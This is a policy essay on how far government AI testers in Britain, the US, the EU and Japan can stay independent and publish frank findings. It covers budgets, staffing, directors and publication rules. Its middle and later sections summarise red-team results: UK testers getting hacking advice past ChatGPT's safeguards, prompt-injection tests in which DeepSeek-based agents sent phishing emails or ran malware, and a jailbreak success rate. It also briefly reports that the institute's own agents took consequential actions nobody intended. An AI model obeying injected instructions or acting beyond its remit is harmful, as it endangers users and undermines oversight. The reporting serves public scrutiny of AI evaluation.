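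The business department took over support for new and growing technology firms, so the institute is now further from the officials who help those firms. But the minister who speaks for the government on AI security still has ties to both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October speech, was published in both departments' names.

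The move and the White House's closer involvement with the US centre both brought evaluators closer to the head of government in 2026. This may help them be heard, but it also means that a Prime Minister who wanted the institute to say less would not have to persuade another department first.

### Before and after the renaming

In his letter of February 2025, Kyle dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A government spokesperson told SC UK, a cybersecurity magazine, that the mandate was "now crystal clear".

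The institute continued its work on dangerous capabilities and on models that might escape human control. Kyle justified the work on loss of control by citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the institute's advisory board. By mid-2026 the institute's research also covered safeguards, models' ability to act on their own, and society's resilience to widespread AI.

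The British institute's research on how AI could influence people's views is closer to free speech, a subject it has abandoned, than its new name would suggest. This research includes a large experiment on the persuasiveness of conversational AI, published in *Science*. Britain seems to have narrowed the institute's remit without confining it to weapons and crime.

The table lists some of the institute's findings about models. It shows how the kind of work changed, but not how much the institute published.

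| Date | Subject | Does it name the models? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Safeguards and abilities of several leading models | No |
| Late 2024 | Pre-release tests with the US centre of one Anthropic and one OpenAI model | Yes |
| *February 2025* | *Kyle renames the institute* | |
| Spring 2026 | Cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| May 2026 | Growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete | Reports a trend across models |
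| July 2026 | Cyber skills of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, tested with the US centre | Yes |
| 2026 | Gap between open and closed models in cyber skills | Yes |
| December 2026 | Attacks on a simulated company network by three OpenAI models | Yes |

The British institute began naming models before it was renamed and continued afterwards. This is its clearest difference from the US centre, which has devoted no report to an American model since its own renaming in 2025. The two bodies had similar parent departments and even tested some models together, so a department's interest in growth cannot by itself explain why the US centre has published no such reports.

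### Findings that companies might not have wanted

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike in many hacking exercises, the designers planted no weakness for the player to find. They worked out how an attacker might get in, and specialists reviewed the security of the design. A model could succeed only by finding a route the designers did not know about.

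GPT-6.2 Astra gained access on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute put the median cost at $168.

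Twelve successes are enough to rule out luck as the main explanation. If the model's true success rate under these conditions were 78 per cent, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher.

The test conditions favoured the model, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary version could not expect the same result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

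A report like this could frighten customers and encourage regulation, so publishing it took some independence. But it did not contradict OpenAI, which had itself rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. The institute said its result supported that rating. OpenAI must also have cooperated, because outsiders cannot switch off the safeguards of a model that runs on the company's computers. The model had been on sale for about two weeks when the report appeared.

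The spring tests were awkward in a different way. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cyber skills. The institute then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of 95 hacking puzzles in subjects such as cryptography and breaking into websites. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent of the hardest puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The institute considered the difference too small to rank one model above the other.

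GPT-5.5 solved one difficult puzzle that involved decoding a compiled program in under 11 minutes for $1.73. It was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic had thought Mythos too risky for wide release, but it could no longer present the model as unique because OpenAI had one that was as skilled.

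The institute's comparison of open and closed models found that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The finding was unwelcome to anyone who thought the leading companies had a comfortable lead. A shorter gap also gives defenders less time to prepare before anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards.

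Ministers disclosed alarming results to Parliament. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement made in September, reported the institute's May finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate the tasks become about five times longer each year, and the newest models were ahead of the trend. The statement also disclosed that the institute's own AI agents, like those of other organisations, had taken consequential actions that nobody intended.

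This record is good evidence that an institute inside a growth ministry can publish worrying findings about named companies. It is weaker evidence that such an institute can publish findings about failed safeguards, because all of these reports measure what a model can do. A company would find it easier to accept a public statement that its product is powerful than a detailed public report that its safeguards had failed.

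The institute does look for such failures. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. The public learns about some of them through system cards, but the companies decide what those include. Google DeepMind would be an even better test, because it is based in London and has a research partnership with the institute. A report on one of its models as blunt as the one on Astra would show that the institute can be frank about the closest thing Britain has to its own frontier company.

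### Who can stop a report

The institute publicly describes its research, budget and access to models in some detail, but it does not explain who approves a report, whether a minister sees it first or whether a company can object. Outsiders have to infer these rules from the institute's legal position and behaviour.

The institute has little legal protection. Its website calls it a directorate, an ordinary division of a department, and no statute gives its director a right to publish. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" it to test models from any source, and a minister who can do that can presumably also tell it to delay a report. No minister is publicly known to have done so, though self-censorship by staff would not be visible to outsiders.

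Government statisticians in Britain have firmer rules. A senior statistician, not a minister, decides the content and timing of official statistics, and ministers normally see the figures no more than 24 hours before everyone else. The government could adopt similar rules for the institute without passing a law. Security officials would need longer than a day to check a report on cyberattacks, but the rules could allow them that time without giving ministers the same early access.

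Companies have a different kind of influence, through access agreements that may let them see a draft or remove trade secrets. Such terms would be normal and often sensible. If testers discover how to disable a safeguard, for example, the company should have time to repair it before criminals read about it. But a reader of a British report cannot tell whether the company removed a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. The institute could fix this by publishing the terms and stating in each report whether the company asked for changes.

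For now, the institute's freedom to publish depends on custom, ministers' consent and companies' willingness to bring it their next model. Custom offers some protection, because a minister who suddenly stopped the reports would have to explain why. But the American centre's habit of publishing did not last.

### Seventeen days without new American models

The most serious threat to the institute's access to new models in 2026 came from Washington. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release documents on the American testing framework. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

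Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a group of American organisations. Two days before the story appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A senior American official defended the policy by saying "they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

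The institute could still test a model after its public release, as any customer can. But it could not get flaws fixed before launch, and the company's safeguards would hide what the model could do without them. The institute could not test a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 even this way.

The administration reversed the request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the two reports 17 days apart. The December tests, which needed versions of OpenAI's models without safeguards, suggest that cooperation has resumed in practice.

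The British institute's parent department did not cause this interruption, and moving the institute to another ministry would not have prevented it. A British law requiring access would not have fully solved the problem either. If Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, a company would have to choose between British law and a request from its own government, and it might delay the British release instead.

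Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest, among other things, that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and certify AI systems for others. The institute could maintain the testing software these firms use and help write the requirements for government contracts. By official estimates, the industry contributes more than £1 billion a year, a figure that could approach £20 billion by 2030.

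This would make the institute more useful to British firms and less dependent on American ones, but it would also give the institute an industry to promote. They half acknowledge this when they say that widening the mandate would need a political decision. The conflict would be milder than in the US centre, because assurance firms profit from careful testing, but it could still arise. If a certified British firm approved a model and the institute later found a serious flaw in the model, an honest report would damage an industry that the institute was supposed to build.

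### Questions in Parliament

Members of both Houses have asked more often about the institute's powers than about its independence from ministers. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began the government's answer by saying that ministers were "hugely optimistic" about AI, then described the institute's commitment to scientific research on serious risks. More than a year later, the institute still has no binding regulatory functions.

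In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities. In another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that regulation of nearly all AI should happen where people use it, and that the institute's role was to build evidence. Ministers have also told the Lords that existing regulators will use its findings. Relying on existing regulators works better for a medical chatbot, which has a medical regulator, than for a general-purpose model that can break into a company's network.

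Asked whether the institute would draw up red lines for AI systems, a minister said it was "very well respected by developers. That is why it has early access" (the exchange appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Developers may respect the institute because its testers are good, but critics worry that its access depends on developers' goodwill.

In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, including no legal right to test models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and weak protection for whistleblowers. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. None of the ten gaps concerns a minister's power over the institute's reports.

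That omission may reflect the institute's good record, since MPs have no British scandal to investigate. It may also reflect the reorganisation, because the committee examines the business department and responsibility for the institute has moved to the Cabinet Office.

Parliament has paid more attention to people who move between government and the companies. In September 2026 the chair of the science committee complained in a letter that Clifford, the author of the Action Plan, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. The letter, published by the House of Commons, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. Clifford does not run the institute, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to develop research programmes with ARIA. If it did so while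 he held both jobs, it would be working with an agency whose chair represented a company it tests.

### The European and Japanese alternatives

The European AI Office has the legal powers that the UK institute lacks, but it has a dual mandate too. It belongs to the European Commission's directorate-general for digital technology, which also supports AI start-ups, research and "AI factories" that give European firms access to supercomputers. The office has separate units for safety, enforcement and innovation, but they all answer to the same director-general and, above that, the same commissioner.

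Under the EU's AI Act, the office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and carry out its own evaluations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot end an investigation by refusing to cooperate. The Act also creates a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a serious risk. The office need not agree with them, but a formal alert would be harder to ignore than an employee's concerns.

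A critical British report may embarrass a company, whereas a European finding can lead to a fine, so companies and foreign governments have more reason to pressure European officials. The office's position resembles that of the old nuclear regulators more than the UK institute's does. Its treatment of a European developer will be a particularly useful test of its independence, because the Commission wants European companies to catch up with American and Chinese ones.

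Japan's institute has less power and fewer causes for dispute. It sits in an agency of the economy ministry, and its best-known publications are guides to evaluating AI systems and to "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Even an excellent guide need not upset any company, so the ministry's willingness to host this work is poor evidence that it would tolerate a damaging report on a leading Japanese model.

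## Money, staff and directors

The UK institute's annual budget is roughly eight times the US centre's. The centre received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop (Gates and Szakal's figure for 2026 is $11.0 million). Its funding was already this low under President Biden, before its purpose changed, so the dates don't support blaming the gap on a Commerce Department preference for promoting AI over testing it.

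The current administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million for 2027, and Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". Jay Obernolte's estimate of close to $100 million a year is far more than the centre's $10 million, but only a little more than Britain already spends (£66 million, or about $89 million). Congress decides the centre's budget and would also decide an independent agency's, so the centre's small budget is poor evidence against its parent department.

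Britain's larger budget is weak evidence that growth ministries fund their testers generously, because the institute began as a prime minister's project. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, so the companies the institute now tests helped make the case for it.

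The New York Times put the institute's government funding at £360 million, more than five years' worth at the present rate. The institute says it has long-term funding commitments, whereas the US centre depends on a yearly vote. A director who knows next year's budget has less reason to worry about how ministers will receive a report.

### Staff numbers and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute has grown quickly. An older page on its website lists "over 30 technical staff", and the institute now has more than 100. Including policy, operations and security staff, the total is about 200, according to its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees probably counts only the technical staff. The US centre started with around a dozen people, and the Associated Press still called it "tiny" in November.

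The British government had to pay above its normal scales to hire technical staff. In two job adverts, *Expression of Interest- Red Team* and *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the institute adds an allowance to an ordinary civil service salary.

| Technical grade | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| Level 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
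| Level 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At the top grade, the allowance is more than half of total pay. The advertised salary for a director was £100,000 to £162,500, so a director starting at the bottom of the range would earn £45,000 less than the best-paid researchers.

At these salaries, the American budget would not buy much. The employer also pays a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base salary, so a researcher at the top grade costs about £165,000 a year before payroll taxes. A hundred of them would cost £16.5 million (about $22 million), excluding computing time. That is a quarter of the UK institute's budget and more than twice the US centre's.

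AI companies pay far more than the British or US government. The top British package is worth about $195,000, and The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers. In the United States, the usual federal pay cap is often half what a new PhD earns at an AI company, and the expert posts in the House bill would narrow that gap for at most 15 people. An independent evaluator on a public budget would also have trouble matching company pay.

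Government testers accept low pay partly because they believe in the work, and a parent department can change the work. Suppose a researcher leaves a $1 million job for the top British package, giving up $805,000 a year, and would not have accepted less. The work must then be worth about $805,000 a year to that researcher. If a minister rewrites the institute's purpose and the researcher values the new work a fifth less, the government would have to raise the salary by $161,000, nearly doubling it, to keep them.

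The US centre has run this risk since June 2025, when people hired to reduce the dangers of AI took on the job of opposing "burdensome" regulation abroad. ABC News reported that people had left the centre but gave no number or reasons, so it is unclear whether the new mission drove anyone out. The UK institute's mission has changed less, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries.

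### The removal of Collin Burns

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the US institute's first director in February 2024. Kelly came from Biden's White House and left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office. New presidents usually replace officials like her, so her departure is weak evidence about the department.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall within days. There are two accounts of why.

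According to press reports, the White House forced Burns out. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked the new director to resign after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes the removal to Anthropic ties and says it came after four days.

The department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a story in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

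The accounts conflict over whether Burns had started the job, but that matters little. They barely conflict over the reason, because "a different direction" doesn't give one. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

If the Post is right, the objection to Burns was closer to a loyalty test than to a concern about conflicts of interest. The reported objection concerned only Anthropic, but Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and a concern about conflicts would have applied to both companies. Officials could reasonably have worried about Burns judging a recent employer and its rivals, but the usual remedy is to make the person sell any shares and stay out of certain decisions for a time.

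The parent department probably did not apply that test, though. Burns's CV listed Anthropic, so the officials who made the choice presumably thought the experience acceptable or even useful. Reuters reported that the White House was starting to help run the centre at about the same time. But the department had left the post unprotected, so an objection from the White House could end an appointment in less than a week. Researchers who consider leaving an AI company for the job will have to weigh that risk as well as the pay.

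### Chris Fall and the acting director

Fall had fewer ties to the AI companies. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at the non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months.

Fall's reasons for resigning are not public (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's statement in April, however, introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning a short stay. The department may have intended a temporary appointment without saying so, but the explanation would be more convincing if it had come before he resigned.

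Fall resigned soon after a dispute in which his centre and his department could easily have seemed to disagree. Lutnick had lifted the June export controls on Anthropic's models after about two weeks. Mitchell reported in July that Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The public heard the centre's opinion from the company it had tested. Nobody has shown that the dispute was connected to Fall's resignation.

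Arvind Raman, who took over as acting head, had become director of the whole agency only three weeks earlier. He had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026). The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The Associated Press found that it still had not done so on 8 November, nearly 16 weeks later, and it appears not to have appointed anyone by early December.

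The vacancy weakens the centre even if Raman does the job well, because he also heads NIST and there is no separate director to object if NIST wants to delay a report. The House bill's freedom for the director to publish would do little to protect the centre's independence while the head of NIST held both posts.

The UK institute's leadership has also changed a good deal. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director in May 2026. By late November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as its directors. Jade Leung became vice-chair in September. The institute now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist, and in October it was inviting interest in the research director job. Losing that much experience in a few months could hurt the institute's work, whatever the reasons.

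The British way of choosing a director gives outsiders more to check. The June advert set out the salary, the criteria and the stages of selection, which included an exercise with the staff. It sought someone comfortable "holding difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it". The department expected the person to stay for three years, though that is not binding, and it still controlled the choice. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Oliver Ilott, the senior official handling the vacancy, moved in August to run the government's AI Taskforce. Part of the Taskforce's job is economic growth. Even so, a minister who wanted to reject a candidate because of a past employer would have to interfere with a published competition.

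### Who may work there

The US centre is part of NIST, so NIST's staffing problems affect it too. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, starting with probationary employees, who are new to their posts and have the weakest legal protection. NIST lost staff in those cuts. The centre was more exposed than NIST's older laboratories because it was founded in late 2023 and was bound to have many recent recruits. The policy was government-wide, so an agency outside the Commerce Department would have faced it too.

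NIST restricted foreign researchers in early 2026. Boulder Reporting Lab, a local news organisation, reported in February that NIST had imposed a three-year limit on international graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who work in its laboratories through university partnerships. Many doctorates take longer, so students could lose access before they finished. Another rule kept foreign associates out at weekends, on federal holidays and after 7 p.m. unless a federal employee escorted them. Sources inside NIST thought the changes could force out hundreds of scientists.

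NIST researchers said managers passed on most of these changes by word of mouth and distributed no written policy. One thought the rules were deliberately vague to make them harder to oppose. Zoe Lofgren and another Democratic member of the House Science Committee sent NIST questions on 28 January and had no answers by their 13 February deadline. They then asked NIST to suspend the limits until Congress could consider them.

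The restrictions covered university researchers across NIST, and the reports do not mention the AI centre. The restrictions could still make it harder for the centre to recruit, because it might later want to hire foreign doctoral students working at NIST. Security is a more likely motive than the department's promotional aims, since driving away scientists does nothing for American competitiveness. But the parent agency made the decision, and a separate evaluator could have set its own policy within the government's general security rules.

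Britain hires more widely. Its institute can recruit people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, and the head of its red team, Xander Davies, is American. But ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten, so a new arrival may have to start on unclassified projects.

The institute also hires faster than the rest of the civil service. British law normally requires officials to be hired on merit through fair and open competition, which makes it harder for ministers to give jobs to their friends. But leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute took this problem in 2024 to the Commission, the independent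 regulator of civil service hiring. The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them, and the Commission approved exceptions for a whole class of posts instead of considering each person separately.

In return, the institute had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the exceptions. The Commission publishes the more senior appointments it approves this way. It was satisfied enough to increase the allowance and extend the method to other organisations. This arrangement seems sensible because the institute gets specialists quickly and someone outside the parent department can notice if the exceptions start going to a minister's allies.

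### Between the institutes and the AI companies

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a company that builds them or in a university group close to one. Irving and Leung both previously led teams at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, whom the Department of Commerce named head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, had also done research there. Their experience is particularly useful because, as The New York Times notes, the UK institute's researchers are not told how companies train their top models. Former insiders can guess where the weak points are, though their knowledge soon goes out of date and confidentiality agreements limit what they can share.

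The institute's red team was skilled enough to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's latest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice in about six hours. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, so employing people from these companies has not stopped it from finding faults in their models.

Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the UK institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, and Hogarth called the choice "expensive". A rule requiring such sales protects the institute's reputation, but it will also put off some good candidates.

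People who sell their shares in AI companies can still have old friends there and may later take jobs there. Staff also move from the institutes to the companies, and Kelly later went to work for Anthropic. Short contracts make such moves more likely. In 2024 the British body, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised a post for 12 to 24 months on loan or secondment. An engineer lent by an AI company on those terms would be testing models while expecting to return to a company that makes them.

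American law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, including any that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. Ethics rules normally bar new employees from specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. Former officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they personally handled, and senior ones may not lobby their old department for a year. In Britain, former civil servants may need approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.

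These rules deal better with lobbying than with the influence of a job that a tester only hopes to get. Suppose a tester's contract ends in March, and in January the tester finds an embarrassing flaw in the model of a company that would be a good place to work. Nobody has discussed a job, so no rule about negotiations applies, but the tester may still describe the flaw a little more gently. Hoping for a job can also encourage testers to find flaws, because AI companies hire people who are good at it, and a brilliant attack on a model may be the best way to impress them. However, companies may be less keen to hire a tester who insisted on publishing the attack.

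A strict ban on testers joining any company whose models they had examined would rule out nearly every major developer, and few people would accept that for £145,000 or less. Longer contracts would help and deter fewer recruits. An institute could also assign each evaluation a second tester with no ties to the company, and publish where its senior staff go when they leave. All of these measures would be feasible within a growth ministry, and the need for them doesn't depend on being in one.

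## Who relies on the findings

Few readers of an evaluation can repeat the tests, so a hospital choosing software or a foreign ministry writing security advice has to trust the result. How much they can learn from it depends on whether the institute would also have published the opposite result.

### What a reader can infer from a report

Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous. A test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 8 of the 80 safe models, which makes 24 adverse findings. The other 76 models get clean findings, but 4 of them are dangerous. If the tester publishes exactly what it finds, a model with a clean report has about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous (4 ÷ 76).

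If officials rewrite half of the adverse findings as clean, the clean group gains 12 models, eight of them dangerous. It then has 88 models, 12 of them dangerous. A model with a clean report now has a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous (12 ÷ 88), even though the testers work as well as before and most clean reports are still true.

Officials can also withhold some or all of the findings rather than change them. Readers then have to interpret the missing results for a model that the institute is known to have tested.

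| What officials do | What the reader sees | Models in that group | Dangerous ones | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Clean report | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Rewrite half of the adverse findings | Clean report | 88 | 12 | 14% |
| Withhold only adverse findings | No report | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| Ban all reports | No report | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Under a complete ban on publication, readers learn nothing from silence, so the chance that a model is dangerous stays at the original one in five. If officials withhold only bad news, silence is as alarming as an adverse report. Suppose a reader thinks the two rules are equally likely and imagines 100 models under each. The institute would be silent about 124 of the 200 models, and 36 of those 124 would be dangerous, so the chance that an unreported model is dangerous is 29 per cent. If an institute announces its publication rule in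 advance, readers don't have to guess which rule applies.

A department that promotes its own country's companies is tempted to make models from rival countries look more dangerous than they are. When the tester is honest, a model with an adverse report has a 67 per cent chance of being dangerous (16 of 24). If officials turn a quarter of the clean findings on foreign models into adverse ones, they add 19 models to the adverse group, only one of them dangerous. The chance falls to 40 per cent (17 of 43), which makes a true warning much less useful to readers.

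### The first DeepSeek report

The US centre's reports on Chinese models are the obvious place to look for this second bias. In September 2025 CAISI, as the centre was then called, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

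The largest differences concerned security. The centre's staff ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents using leading American models. In the simulation, some agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

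The centre also found that DeepSeek's models were more expensive. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average for similar results.

Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Readers got the measurements and a sales pitch for American products from the same department, in the same document.

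Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". Hartford also has an interest in the matter, since he builds open models, some deliberately without safeguards. Part of the essay attacks the claim that DeepSeek hid spying software in its models, but the centre did not allege this in any of its key findings. Hartford also complained that the centre had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. It had included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, though a single model is a weak basis for comparison.

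Two of Hartford's objections are stronger. Outsiders could not rerun the private benchmarks, and the centre counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives without checking whether American models had an American slant. DeepSeek's models repeated the party's narratives four times as often as American ones. The government chose to test for these narratives. Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for this work, and State and Commerce officials had already been quietly grading Chinese models on how closely they followed the party line, according to *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

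Still, Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and attributed this to a smaller budget for safety training. Readers have some reason to believe a measurement when even a critic this hostile accepts it and disputes only what it means.

### Eight months behind

CAISI's next report on DeepSeek drew more technical criticism. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

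To combine nine benchmarks into one score, the centre borrowed a method from school testing. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher succeeds 73 per cent of the time. The centre's staff found the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fitted all the results, then converted the ability values to a scale like the one used to rank chess players. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than 12 times DeepSeek's.

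The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
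| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, pointed out that the first three rows account for nearly all of the gap, and each has a weakness. The centre gave DeepSeek only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated its results on the rest. PortBench is private, and the centre scored the reasoning test differently from the public leaderboard. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* added that the centre "likely has its own political agenda", and that a private index showed a steady gap, while the centre's results showed a widening one.

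The centre has a good reply to some of this. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. There is also a legitimate reason to keep a test private, because developers may have trained a model, deliberately or not, on public questions, and it will then do well on public tests and worse on new ones. But a tester who picked private tests to embarrass DeepSeek would get the same pattern, so the centre's own data cannot settle the argument.

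Anyone can download and run DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, so other people's data can help check the eight-month figure. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched an Anthropic model released five months earlier when tested on short hacking tasks. On a longer simulated attack, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been among the leaders in cyber skills. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Its later comparison of open-weight and closed models, which includes open models from every country, gives an average gap of four months since January 2026. Eight months is therefore at the high end of what others found, but not far from their results.

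The centre also published results that did not suit its department. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. The British comparison found a much larger gap, with DeepSeek at $0.28 a task against $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The results differ partly because the two bodies used different tasks and the centre deliberately looked for a cheap American rival, as a careful buyer would.

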